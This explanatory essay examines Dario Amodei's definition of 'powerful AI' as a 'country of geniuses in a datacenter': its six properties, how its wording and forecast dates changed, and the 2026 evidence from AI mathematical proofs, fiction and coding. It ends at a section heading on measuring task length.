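# Powerful AI as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter"

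## Where the definition comes from and what it says

"Powerful AI" is the term that Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, uses for a future AI system that would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, work alone for weeks, and run as millions of fast copies. He also calls it a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Both expressions come from his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (Amodei, 2024), in which he described what the world might look like if such a system arrived and everything went right. He predicted, among other things, that 50 to 100 years of progress in biology would happen in 5 to 10. Amodei and Anthropic have since restated the definition, with some changes, in advice to the White House and in an essay on AI's dangers. They have also made several forecasts of when the system will arrive.

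Amodei came to AI from biology. He has a doctorate in biophysics from Princeton and did postdoctoral research at Stanford's medical school, according to EDRM's *Dario Amodei’s Essay on AI, ‘Machines of Loving Grace’* (2024). He later became vice president of research at OpenAI and left in 2021 to co-found Anthropic with his sister Daniela. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that he entered the field in 2014 because he expected AI to become the most effective way to speed up medical research. His company is trying to build the kind of AI he defines, and he admits that this is awkward. One reason he gave in 2024 for having said little about AI's benefits was that AI companies can sound like propagandists when they describe them.

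Amodei needed a threshold because most of the essay is about what happens after powerful AI arrives. He set aside whether and when it will arrive, assumed that it will come reasonably soon, and asked what the next 5 to 10 years could bring in health, neuroscience, economic development, governance and work. That prediction needs a starting point, so he used the definition to mark when "the 5-10 year clock starts counting". He used a similar image, a starting gun, in Dwarkesh Patel's February 2026 interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. Once powerful AI exists, people still have to discover cures, manufacture them, get them past regulators and distribute them.

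Amodei dislikes AGI (artificial general intelligence), the usual name for a threshold of this kind. In a footnote reproduced in manuhortet's *Comments on "Machines of Loving Grace" by Dario Amodei*, he calls AGI an imprecise term that has picked up science-fiction baggage and hype, and offers "Expert-Level Science and Engineering" as another substitute. His preference had limited effect. Business Insider's *Here's how Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei defines artificial general intelligence* (2024) reported "powerful AI" under the name AGI, and by February 2026 Amodei was using both terms in conversation with Patel.

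Amodei has also given a reason to distrust thresholds in general. In an interview that Schacht quotes on a personal website, he compares AGI to talk of supercomputers in 1995. Computers were getting faster, and people could correctly say that they would one day be fast enough to sequence the genome, but there was no particular moment at which supercomputers came into existence. He thinks AI is on a similar smooth exponential. If he is right, the definition describes one point in a gradual process, and two careful observers could disagree by a year or more about when AI reached that point.

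### Models, copies and agents

Amodei expects powerful AI to resemble today's large language models, though he allows for a different architecture or for several interacting models. A large language model is a program that takes in text (and now often images and sound) and produces text one small piece, or token, at a time. Its output depends on billions of numbers called weights, which start out random and change during training. In the first stage, pre-training, the model predicts the next token across trillions of tokens, mostly from human writing, and the training process adjusts the weights after each batch to reduce errors. In reinforcement learning, the model then attempts tasks such as mathematics problems or programming jobs, and the training process adjusts the weights to make successful approaches more likely.

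Models improve at a fairly predictable rate as developers add computing power and data. Researchers call these regularities scaling laws. Amodei and his co-founders were among the first to document them, and he relies heavily on them in his forecasts.

Training a large model occupies many chips for weeks or months and produces one set of weights. The developer can then load those weights onto as many chips as it has, and each running copy, or instance, works on its own task. A copy can take into account only the text in its context window. In February 2026 Amodei put a long context at about a million tokens, which he thought would take a person days or weeks to read. Running one copy takes only a small part of the hardware that training needs, so a company that has just finished training a large model already owns enough machines to run the many copies that make up the "country".

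An agent is a model that uses tools, such as a web browser, to take a series of actions toward a goal without a person directing each step. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. Amodei gave Patel the example of OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer use, on which scores had risen from roughly 15% to 65–70% in about fifteen months. He was quoting from memory, and added that benchmarks are always imperfect measures. His own definition doesn't include a benchmark for any of its parts.

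### The six properties

A system counts as powerful AI, on Amodei's definition, if it has all of the following. The order is his.

1. It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, among which he names biology, programming, mathematics, engineering and writing. It can prove unsolved theorems, write extremely good novels and build difficult software from scratch.
2. It has every interface open to a person who works remotely: text, audio, video, mouse and keyboard, and the internet. Through these it can order materials, direct experiments, and give instructions to people or take them, all with more skill than the most capable humans in the world.
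3. It works on its own. People can hand it a task that takes hours, days or weeks, and it goes away and does the task as a smart employee would, coming back with questions where it needs to.
4. It has no body, but it can control existing tools, robots and laboratory equipment through a computer. In theory it could design new equipment for its own use.
5. The hardware that trained it can run millions of copies, and each copy takes in information and acts at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. Slow software and the slow physical world may hold it back.
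6. The copies can work on unrelated tasks, or work together as human colleagues do, perhaps with some groups of copies specially trained for particular jobs.

Intelligence, interfaces, autonomy and the control of tools describe a single copy of the AI, which would amount to one very good remote scientist. The number of copies, their speed and their teamwork describe a population, and they are what make the copies a "country" of geniuses.

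The most demanding requirement is easy to overlook because it comes at the end of the item about interfaces. There, Amodei asks for more skill than the best humans have in everything a remote worker does, which goes well beyond the comparison with Nobel winners that most people remember. On a literal reading, a model that outdid every laureate at mathematics would still fail if it were a mediocre laboratory manager, bought reagents carelessly, or was slow to see what matters in an hour of video.

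The phrase "most relevant fields" is also loose, because it doesn't specify which fields are relevant or how many of them count as most. Amodei based the figure of "millions" of copies on how large he expected computer clusters to be by about 2027. The definition requires all of the properties together, so a system with only five of them does not count as the arrival of powerful AI.

Summaries of the list have tended to omit parts of it. Business Insider counted seven properties because it separated speed from the number of copies, which is harmless. But it reduced the fourth item to the absence of a body and left out the control of laboratory equipment, which is the part that matters for a prediction about biology. manuhortet listed five properties and left out the physical tools altogether.

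### How the wording changed

Anthropic (2025) gave its own definition of powerful AI, with four properties, five months after the essay. The definition appeared in the company's March 6, 2025 response to a White House Office of Science and Technology Policy request for advice on a national AI plan. In January 2026, Amodei repeated the original six properties almost word for word in *The Adolescence of Technology* and added a thought experiment. He asked readers to imagine being the national security adviser of a major state when a literal country of geniuses appears somewhere in the world in about 2027. The country in the thought experiment is a good deal stronger than the one he had just defined.

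| | October 2024 essay | March 2025 submission | January 2026 thought experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | "smarter than a Nobel Prize winner" in most relevant fields | "matching or exceeding" Nobel winners in most disciplines | "much more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, statesman, or technologist" |
| Interfaces | All those of a remote worker, with more skill than the best humans | All those of a digital worker, with no stated level of skill | Not specified |
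| Length of tasks | Hours, days or weeks | Hours, days or weeks | Not specified |
| Physical tools | Existing tools, robots and laboratory equipment | Laboratory equipment, robots and manufacturing tools | Not specified |
| Copies | Millions | Absent from the list | 50 million people |
| Speed | Roughly 10 to 100 times human | Absent from the list | "hundreds of times faster", but ten actions to a human's one |

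The submission lowers the bar in three places. First, "matching" admits a system that is only as good as a laureate, while the essay required a better one. Second, the system no longer needs more skill than the best humans at all remote work, only the ability to use the interfaces. Third, and most significantly, the submission drops the requirements for copies and speed. Taken literally, its four properties would fit a single system that thinks at human pace and is very expensive to run. Anthropic still kept the phrase about a country of geniuses, and explained it as a concentration of intellectual capability. The submission also omits writing from the named fields and no longer mentions novels.

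Anthropic may not have intended any change. The submission refers readers to the 2024 essay for a fuller account, and a company writing to civil servants has good reason to be brief. But Anthropic, as a company, also gave the government a date in the March document, so anyone checking whether that forecast came true has to decide which list it was about. The two lists could be met years apart if single brilliant systems come well before cheap and plentiful ones.

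The thought experiment, by contrast, makes a stronger claim. The AI is now "much more capable" than "any" Nobel Prize winner, rather than "smarter" than "a Nobel Prize winner", and the comparison also includes statesmen and technologists. The six properties do not include skill at statecraft, unless the one about interfaces is read as covering it. The population is now set at 50 million. The speeds are harder to reconcile. Amodei writes that AI systems can operate hundreds of times faster than humans, which is above his own range of 10 to 100 times, but then gives the country only ten cognitive actions for each human one, which is the bottom of that range. Delays from software and the physical world might explain the difference, but he does not say so.

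Elsewhere in the same essay he expects AI to be "better than humans at essentially everything" within a few years, and in a footnote he speaks of AI "more capable than everyone". He uses these phrases to make a point about risk vividly, not to redefine powerful AI. Amodei says outright that he is repeating the old definition, and his forecasts in that essay are best read as forecasts of the six properties. The looser phrases matter mainly because people quote them, and someone who has heard only the January version will think powerful AI requires far more capability than someone who has read only the March one.

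### The predicted dates

In October 2024 Amodei wrote that powerful AI could come "as early as 2026" but could also take much longer. He was describing the earliest plausible date, and he gave no odds.

Anthropic's March 2025 submission to the White House contains two forecasts. Anthropic wrote that powerful AI "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027", and in the introduction that the technology "will be built during this Administration", which ends in January 2029. In a summary on its website, Anthropic made a stronger claim, saying it expected powerful AI systems to "emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". This version replaced "could" with "will" and left out most of 2027. The summary credits the expectation to *Machines of Loving Grace*, but Amodei wrote nothing that definite there. The website's forecast is the most useful of the three for checking Anthropic's accuracy, because it says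 "will" and covers only a few months.

In January 2026 Amodei wrote that powerful AI could be as little as one to two years away, which means early 2027 to early 2028, but again allowed that it could be considerably further out. He saw "a decent chance" of the short timetable and a very strong chance that powerful AI would arrive within the next few years. These estimates were for what AI would be able to do, and he added in a footnote that many of the consequences for society might take a few years longer.

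Amodei first gave odds a month later, in the interview with Patel, when he put the chance of a country of geniuses within ten years at 90%. He attributed about half of the remaining 10% to events that nobody can rule out, such as an invasion of Taiwan that destroys the chip factories, and the rest to doubt about tasks whose results are hard to check. His examples were planning a mission to Mars, making a discovery on the scale of the gene-editing tool CRISPR, and writing a novel. Two of these three tasks are close to the core of the definition, so a system that could do everything checkable but none of them would be enormously useful and still fall short of the first property.

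Later in the same conversation, Amodei raised the ten-year figure to "99%, 95%". When Patel asked when an AI would be as good as a human video editor with six months in the job, Amodei answered that this would come with the country of geniuses, in one to two years, "maybe one to three". He called that a hunch and "more like a 50/50 thing". The February forecast therefore amounts to about even odds by early 2028 or early 2029, depending on whether one uses his two-year or three-year limit. He also recalled his 2024 forecast as "2026, maybe 2027", which is firmer than what he had written, and said he would not be surprised to be off by a year or two.

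By June, Amodei had made the forecast conditional. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), he wrote that powerful AI is likely if the scaling laws hold for "only a year or two longer", which points to a date between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

The earliest date for powerful AI has slipped from 2026 in the first essay to late 2026 in the submission, early 2027 as of January 2026, and mid-2027 as of June. Over those twenty months, powerful AI stayed roughly a year or two away, a pattern that critics of AI forecasts will recognize. But the claims also grew stronger as the dates moved. Nothing that happens in 2026 can refute the claim that powerful AI "could come as early as" that year, whereas a forecast that it is "likely", even with a condition, can turn out wrong. Amodei was also open about the margin of error, and a slip of a year is within it.

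As of early December 2026, neither Amodei nor Anthropic appears to have said that the threshold has been crossed. In February Amodei said, "We don't have that now," and added that if the country of geniuses existed, everyone in Washington would know it. That test seems to conflict with the image of a smooth curve with no discrete point on it. In September, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer because it was increasingly helping to build its successors. He argued for slowing down to gain time before models reach critical levels of capability. In November he wrote that AI was overtaking humans "in domain after domain".

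In the September essay, Amodei wrote that AI could cure most major diseases "in the next 5–10 years", counting from the date of the essay. In 2024 he had counted the same span from the arrival of powerful AI. Either he now thought that arrival was so close that the difference no longer mattered, or he had left out the condition that powerful AI must arrive first.

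## What it means to be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner

Most people who quote Amodei's definition quote its first property, that the AI is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner, and they can mean three different things by it. They can mean that the AI is better than laureates at their own subjects, for example better at immunology than people who won the prize for work in immunology. They can mean that it is better than a typical laureate in whatever field comes up, which is an easier test because most laureates are outsiders in most fields. Or they can mean that it can produce the kind of work that wins prizes, whatever else it can or can't do.

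A chemistry laureate would answer a question about algebraic topology as an intelligent amateur. An AI that knew every subject as well as a good graduate student would therefore outperform almost any laureate in almost every field, but lose to each laureate in their own. Models had probably met that low standard by February 2026, when Amodei told Patel that they were beginning to do the work of PhDs and professionals.

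A system without general intelligence can produce prize-worthy work. AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, earned two of its makers a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Conversely, an AI might do all of a laureate's everyday work better than the laureate and still never make a prizewinning discovery, because prizes depend on much besides ability.

Nobel committees reward a particular achievement, sometimes half a century later. In 1911, Peyton Rous reported a virus that causes tumors in chickens, and he received his prize in 1966. Luck plays a part. Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson were trying to get rid of noise in a radio antenna when they found radiation left over from the Big Bang. The number of collaborators also matters, since no more than three people can share a science prize. The choice of problem may matter most, because an equally able scientist who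 spends thirty years on a problem without solving it gets nothing. And laureates are not reliably brilliant even in their own subjects. In 1953, a year before he won the chemistry prize, Linus Pauling published a structure for DNA that broke elementary rules of chemistry.

The prize also fits Amodei's list of fields badly, since only biology, of the five he names, has a science prize that matches it reasonably well. Mathematics and programming have no Nobel. Their nearest equivalents are the Fields Medal and Abel Prize in mathematics and the Turing Award in computing. Engineers win occasionally, as Jack Kilby did in 2000 for his part in inventing the integrated circuit. Writers have the literature prize, but critics dispute the choice every year.

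Amodei never says which reading he means, but his predictions depend on the AI being better than laureates in their own fields. He wants it to act as a "virtual biologist" who designs experiments, invents new methods and tells people in the laboratory what to do next. Neither a well-read amateur nor a tool that excels at only one task could do that job.

### One ability or many

In a footnote, Amodei defines intelligence as a general problem-solving capability that applies across diverse domains and includes reasoning, learning, planning and creativity. He concedes that researchers dispute whether intelligence is a single thing. Some think "intelligence" is a label for a collection of separate abilities, while others believe a general factor, called *g*, underlies them all. He leaves that debate "for another time".

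The evidence for *g* comes from testing people. Those who do well on one kind of mental test, such as vocabulary, tend to do well on others, such as arithmetic or mentally rotating shapes. We can therefore reasonably guess that a person who can prove a deep theorem will also learn chemistry quickly. But a correlation across people is weak evidence about machines, which acquire their skills differently, and Amodei himself told Patel that AI's abilities are "a little bit uneven".

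The major mathematical results of 2026 are also evidence about models' abilities in biology and writing if intelligence is a single ability, but each field needs its own evidence if intelligence is a set of separate abilities. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, describes the second possibility as a counterintuitive world in which models solve the hardest problems in mathematics but struggle to plan a wedding.

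### Three other tests modeled on great scientists

Others have also used great scientists as a standard for AI, each focusing on a different part of what those scientists do.

In 2016, the systems biologist Hiroaki Kitano challenged researchers to build, by 2050, a highly autonomous AI system that makes discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize. He later called this the Nobel Turing Challenge. The name refers partly to Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person. In Kitano's version, the AI's scientific work would be good enough to pass for that of the best human scientists. This matches the reading in which an AI must produce prize-worthy work, but it also requires autonomy. AlphaFold doesn't meet that requirement, because people chose the problem, designed the program and interpreted the results.

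Kitano doubted that a machine would need to work as human scientists do. People have to choose their questions carefully because each can pursue only a few. A machine might generate enormous numbers of hypotheses and test them all, including the dull and unfashionable ones, which would make up for its weaker judgment about which are worth testing. This depends on tests requiring few resources, which is true only in some fields.

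Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind and one of the two Nobel laureates for AlphaFold, suggested training a model only on what people knew up to about 1911 and seeing whether it arrives at general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915. The model couldn't recite the theory, since it would be missing from the training data, but physicists could easily recognize it.

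The experiment would be hard to run. Someone would have to remove every text written after 1911, including later footnotes and introductions to old books, and what remained would be tiny compared with the trillions of tokens used to train a modern model. A failure might show only that the model had too little training data. The model would also start with most of the ingredients, because by 1911 Einstein had published special relativity and had begun to work out how gravity bends light, Bernhard Riemann's geometry of curved spaces was over fifty years old, and astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit drifted in a way that Newton's theory couldn't explain. And if the experimenters asked the model to reconcile gravity with special relativity, they would be giving it a problem that Einstein had to identify for himself.

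Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, thinks today's models lack the ability to question accepted ideas. In a March 2025 essay, *The Einstein AI Model*, he disagreed with Amodei and predicted that we would get a country of "yes-men on servers" instead. Wolf had been an excellent student but, to his surprise, a mediocre researcher. He drew on that experience to argue that students succeed by giving answers the examiner already has, whereas Copernicus and Einstein succeeded by doubting what their teachers and textbooks took for granted. He complained that even difficult AI benchmarks consist of questions with known answers, so training a model to score well on them makes it a better student without making it a better scientist.

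One reply is that Wolf describes a rare kind of scientist. Many laureates answered questions that everyone in their field was already asking. Max Perutz spent more than twenty years working out the structure of hemoglobin, which biochemists of his time already knew was important. An AI that answers such questions meets the standard set by many laureates, but not the one set by Einstein. Amodei includes creativity in his definition of intelligence, though, so he can't dismiss Wolf's objection as irrelevant. The first substantial evidence on that objection came from mathematics in 2026.

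### Unsolved theorems

Proving unsolved theorems is the easiest to check of Amodei's three examples of what powerful AI could do. As he worded it, it is also a low standard, because mathematicians prove new theorems every week, most of which interest very few people. By 2025 AI was at about this level. Javier Gómez-Serrano and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, on 67 problems. It improved slightly on the best known solution to 23 of them and matched it on another 36. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), Gómez-Serrano thought an expert might have obtained any one of those results with a few months' work.

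In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, an 80-year-old guess by Paul Erdős about how often the same distance can recur among points in a plane. Williams describes it as the first somewhat famous problem that a language model solved. The problems solved after it were much more famous.

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, mathematicians had not known whether a smooth three-dimensional flow could break down, with its speed growing without limit in a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth a million dollars. In September 2026 OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a proof, found by an internal system, that breakdown can happen. According to the company's account, quoted in Willison (2026), OpenAI heard rumors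 on September 1 that two Millennium problems had been solved, and set its agents to work on all the open ones. The agents had a solution after about 88 hours. Another model then took 17 hours to translate it into Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

The agents had earlier work to draw on. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had worked on related problems for almost a year, making heavy use of Claude and OpenAI's coding tool Codex, and had a breakthrough on August 15. Tao (2026), a mathematician at UCLA, explained that they had extended an approach by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. This approach builds a solution by repeatedly adding small, rapidly varying corrections. The existing flow amplifies each correction until it dominates just before the breakdown. According to Buckmaster, OpenAI's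 team was following a similar approach and sent its first prompt only after news of his work reached the company. He asked whether the model had trained on his Codex sessions. OpenAI told him that the model did not look up user data, but did not answer his question about training. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reported that the company denied all the allegations circulating about the proof's origins.

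Even if OpenAI is right on every disputed point, people had already done the groundwork, and a credible rumor that a problem has been solved helps anyone deciding where to spend effort. But human mathematicians also build on other people's methods and hear rumors, and none had finished this problem in 90 years.

On November 20 Alpöge and Buckmaster released a stronger result, in which the fluid breaks down with no outside force. They and Matei Coiculescu did the same for the related Euler equations. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, credits both results to the mathematicians, working with heavy AI assistance.

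**Unique Games and VP ≠ VNP.** On October 6, OpenAI released several hundred papers. One proved the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimization problems, doing even slightly better than the standard approximate methods is infeasible. Computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that Dana Moshkovitz, who had spent years on the conjecture, recognized a completely new construction in the proof. Humans seem to have contributed little. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that the company gave the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each.

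On November 23, first Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, as Aaronson recounts in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). The problem, posed in the late 1970s, concerns the determinant and the permanent, two quantities computed from a square table of numbers. Their formulas differ only in some plus and minus signs. Computers can calculate the determinant quickly, but the new proofs establish that no comparably short sequence of additions and multiplications will give the permanent.

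The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, is a conjecture about where the zeta function equals zero. The locations of these zeros determine how closely mathematicians can estimate the number of primes up to a given size. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that a staff member had asked an unreleased version of Claude to try to resolve the hypothesis. Claude failed, but it showed that at least 67.2% of the zeros obey the hypothesis, up from the previous lower bound of 41.6%. On November 20 Alpöge released a full proof, found with Claude and written in 17 million lines of Lean.

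*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) certified the proof a day later. Dozens of people had compiled the code. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem it proves exactly matches experts' existing statement of the hypothesis, and several separately written checkers accepted the proof. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that he checked all 175,187 files himself and found no errors and no assumptions beyond Lean's three standard axioms.

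Alpöge contributed more to this result than people seem to have contributed to the other AI proofs. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces much of his account. Alpöge planned to combine two quite different ideas that worked in a simplified setting, and he guided Claude to the right analogous situation for the real problem. After that, he writes, Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". For example, the argument repeats a construction in a chain, and Claude amazed him by proposing to make the chain as long as the square root of the quantity under study, which he expected would astonish other mathematicians too.

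Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, concludes that current AI could not have produced the proof alone. Claude's failure in August supports him, although that was an earlier attempt, possibly with a weaker model. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* also judged that the proof seems to have needed its human guide's expertise, "unlike other recent AI-powered results". An AI that needs an exceptional mathematician to point it in the right direction falls short of the autonomy that Amodei's definition also requires, but it may still be better than that mathematician at most of the work.

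The names on the papers don't reliably show who did what. Since May, OpenAI has signed its results only as "OpenAI", and a spokesperson told Quanta Magazine that one of them was the work of everyone at the company. Anthropic lists Claude as an author, and Google DeepMind still lists its researchers.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI's dangers whom Mowshowitz quotes, points out that people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as the problem to watch. Its solution therefore can't be explained by companies trying thousands of problems and announcing the ones that happened to suit AI, as a skeptic could also have said of the results before November. People also expected the hypothesis to stay unsolved for longer. A week earlier, the forecasting site Metaculus had forecast a solution in 2035, and Williams reports that Tao had recently speculated about an AI-assisted proof in 2050.

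Several critics accept that the proof is correct but deny that it is great mathematics. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that a proof should be intelligible, shareable and, above all, a source of understanding. The Lean code does not yet meet that standard. McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's remark that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Rubinstein has begun a guide for human readers, with help from three AI systems. Its second draft was 265 pages long and still relied on thirteen hypotheses that it did not prove.

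This matters for the comparison with laureates because explaining a result is part of what great scientists do, and a scientist whose discovery no colleague could follow would struggle to win a prize for it. But the objection is about the write-up in the first days after the proof, and it may not hold for long, because mathematicians have the whole argument and AI can help them digest it.

Wolf's objection has held up better, since people posed every one of these problems. In *On creativity, the Riemann hypothesis, powers of two and the death machine*, the Swedish mathematician Häggström (2026) describes a colleague who argued, within a week of the proof, that AI can't be creative because none has posed a question on a par with Riemann's. Häggström considers this a frantic moving of the goalposts. He has a point, since hardly any human mathematician has posed such a question either, and a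 test that most Fields medalists would fail can't be the test for matching them. Finding a long proof also requires repeatedly deciding what to try next, and Moshkovitz's comment suggests that at least one of the AI proofs contains a new idea. Still, nobody has shown an AI opening up a field of mathematics by asking about something that people had overlooked.

By December 2026, AI had proved several previously unsolved theorems, which was Amodei's example. It had very probably also met the stricter standard of outperforming the best mathematicians, at least at proving theorems. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, expects people to look back on the proof as the moment when AI overtook humans in "arguably the most difficult of human mental endeavours".

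Theoretical physics offers a smaller piece of evidence of the same kind. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra et al., 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 50 unpublished research calculations, each of which would typically take a world expert up to about a day. The model got the right final answer on 49, at an average cost of less than three dollars each. In several cases, graders first marked the model wrong, then found the mistake in the human solution. These are laureate-level calculations, and no laureate could do them for so little money. But the researchers set well-defined problems, so the test didn't measure the ability to choose which calculation to do, which is what a physicist's reputation rests on.

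### Extremely good novels

There is less evidence on fiction, and it is less favorable to AI. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers* (2025), Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon asked three AI models and writers trained at leading creative-writing programs to write passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 award-winning authors. Readers then compared pairs of passages without knowing who or what had written them.

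When the models had only instructions and examples, expert readers strongly preferred the human passages, with an odds ratio of 0.13 for writing quality (1 means no preference, and lower values favor the humans). Ordinary readers were divided. After the researchers further trained ChatGPT on each author's complete works, experts preferred the AI passages, with odds ratios of 1.87 for quality and 8.16 for faithfulness to the author's style.

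The study's title is accurate, but the study shows only that AI can write short passages that experts like, not that it can write extremely good novels. A novel is a couple of hundred times longer than these passages and needs a coherent plot, characters who change, and a reason to exist, none of which a few paragraphs can test. The AI also won by imitating a particular author after training on that author's books, while the authors it imitated had to invent their own styles. In February 2026, Amodei himself still listed writing a novel among the few tasks he slightly doubted AI would be able to do. However, the models in the study were more than a year old by December 2026, and later ones may well write better without special training.

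### Difficult codebases from scratch

A codebase is all the source code of a piece of software, and "from scratch" excludes the easier and more common job of changing an existing program. Much of the public argument about AI and programming has instead been about how much code AI writes. Amodei complained to Patel that people had misunderstood his predictions on this. He described a series of stages. First a model writes 90% of the lines of code, which he called a very weak criterion, and then it writes all of them. Next it does 90% of a software engineer's tasks from end to end, including setting up machines, testing features and writing memos, and finally it does all of those tasks. In February 2026 he thought that AI was almost there for software engineering. Patel was not convinced that lines of code measure anything, since compilers (the programs that translate code into machine instructions)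 have for decades written nearly all the instructions that computers run.

One of the best-documented cases also involved a compiler. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, published by Anthropic in February 2026, describes how the researcher Nicholas Carlini set sixteen copies of Claude to write one without internet access. After about two weeks and $20,000, they had 100,000 lines of code that could compile the Linux operating system for three kinds of chip. Carlini reported that the compiler relied on existing software for some steps and produced slow code, and that toward the end new features often broke old ones. Claude wrote a difficult codebase from scratch, but an expert team would have written a better one.

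The Riemann proof is far larger. Alpöge's library has 17 million lines, which Williams thinks is probably more Lean than humans have ever written. Its only direct dependency is Mathlib, the shared collection of mathematics in Lean. *A Riemann proof made with Claude arrives open to any checker* (Linford, 2026) reports that in the same month the company Axiom Math turned the Stacks Project, a 7,500-page reference work on algebraic geometry, into about 16 million lines of Lean and found dozens of flawed statements in the original. However, Axiom Math was translating an existing text that already contained most of the ideas.

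A formal proof is unusual software because nobody uses it, its purpose never changes, and it is finished once it compiles and states the right theorem. A proof is not better for being longer, and a shortened version of the Riemann proof was available by November 25. The compiler was also easy to check. Other C compilers already exist and engineers have written thousands of tests for them, so Claude could always find out whether a piece of its work was right. The makers of a new hospital records system have no comparable way to check their work. They have to discover what doctors need, and they learn about many of their mistakes from complaints. AI meets Amodei's example on a plain reading of his words, but neither the proof nor the compiler settles the harder question of whether it can do the same for software with vague requirements.

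### Why checkable work came first

In each of these fields, AI has done best where someone can check its work quickly and easily. Amodei drew this distinction when he spoke to Patel in February. He was very confident about tasks that people can verify, and predicted that AI would handle end-to-end coding within one or two years. His remaining doubt was about tasks that are harder to verify, such as the Mars mission, the CRISPR-scale discovery and the novel.

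Automatic checking helps both when a model is trained and when it is used. Reinforcement learning requires a verdict on each of millions of attempts. Lean can check a proof automatically, and a set of tests can check a program. For a novel, the developer must pay people to read drafts or train another model to predict their judgments, and both methods can reward writing that only makes a good first impression. When the model is used, a checker that recognizes correct proofs lets thousands of agents try thousands of ideas, and it doesn't matter that nearly all of them fail. Novels have no such checker, so a publisher with ten thousand drafts, one of them superb, would still have to find it.

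Marcus makes this the center of his case against reading too much into the Riemann proof. Alpöge and Claude depended on Lean and on Mathlib, a library of over two million lines that a large community had built over years. Medicine, business and robotics have nothing comparable. He compares the proof to Deep Blue's 1997 victory over the chess champion Garry Kasparov, an amazing feat by a special-purpose machine that led to little outside chess. *After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026) reports that Buckmaster had mentioned the same match in September, though he seems to have been thinking of how Kasparov felt. Marcus's comparison is unfair to Claude in one respect, because Deep Blue could only play chess, while Claude is a general model that also writes compilers and passable prose.

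Amodei believes that skill at tasks whose results can be checked carries over to tasks whose results can't. Patel suggested that Amodei's emphasis on verification showed a lack of faith in the models' ability to generalize, since people get good at both kinds of work. Amodei replied that models were already showing "substantial generalization" from checkable tasks to uncheckable ones. Earlier in the interview he had offered a precedent from older language models. GPT-1, an early OpenAI model, learned from a narrow collection of fiction, and getting better at predicting that text did little to improve its handling of other kinds. GPT-2 learned from a broad sample of the internet, and general ability began to appear. He expects reinforcement learning to follow the same pattern as it moves from mathematics contests to code and then to many other tasks. Amodei gave no measurement in the interview,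 and the fiction study shows how far general models without special training still trailed good writers in 2025.

The line between the two kinds of task is also less sharp than it sounds. Biologists can verify a gene-editing tool by trying it on cells and seeing whether it cuts where it should. But they can't run that test a million times in an afternoon, or learn in advance whether an odd finding about bacteria deserves five years of work. It may be more useful to ask how long a check takes and how much it costs. Lean can check a step of a proof in a fraction of a second. An experiment on cells takes days or weeks, a clinical trial takes years, and readers may never agree about a novel.

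Amodei allows for a future in which AI does all the verifiable work and much, but not all, of the rest. Such a system would be far ahead of any laureate in mathematics and programming but behind the best people in writing, with biology somewhere in between. Whether it counted as powerful AI would depend on how one interprets "most relevant fields".

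## Working alone on tasks that take days or weeks

Powerful AI must also be able to work alone for days or weeks as a smart employee would, "asking for clarification as necessary", as Amodei puts it. An employee with a two-week assignment has to work out what her manager really wants, find the right files, email the colleague who remembers how the old system works, and realize on the fourth day that her first approach has failed. She also has to judge which problems are worth interrupting someone for. An AI would need the same judgment, because asking a question every ten minutes would save nobody any time and never asking could mean spending two weeks on the wrong thing.

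The interface property matters for working alone because a long assignment seldom stays inside one program. Over two weeks, a remote worker may read papers, join video calls, order supplies and click through badly designed software. If the AI can't handle one of these, a person has to step in.

Amodei doesn't specify whether the hours, days and weeks a task takes are a human's or the AI's own. The two readings differ greatly because he expects each copy to work at 10 to 100 times human speed. A task that fills a person's 40-hour week would take such a copy between 24 minutes and four hours. If the AI itself ran nonstop for a week, it would do 1,680 to 16,800 hours of human work, or about ten months to eight years of one employee's time. Human time is the more natural reading, since he compares the AI to an employee. It is also the better measure of difficulty, because a slow or wasteful system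 can run for two weeks on an easy job.

### How METR measures the length of a task

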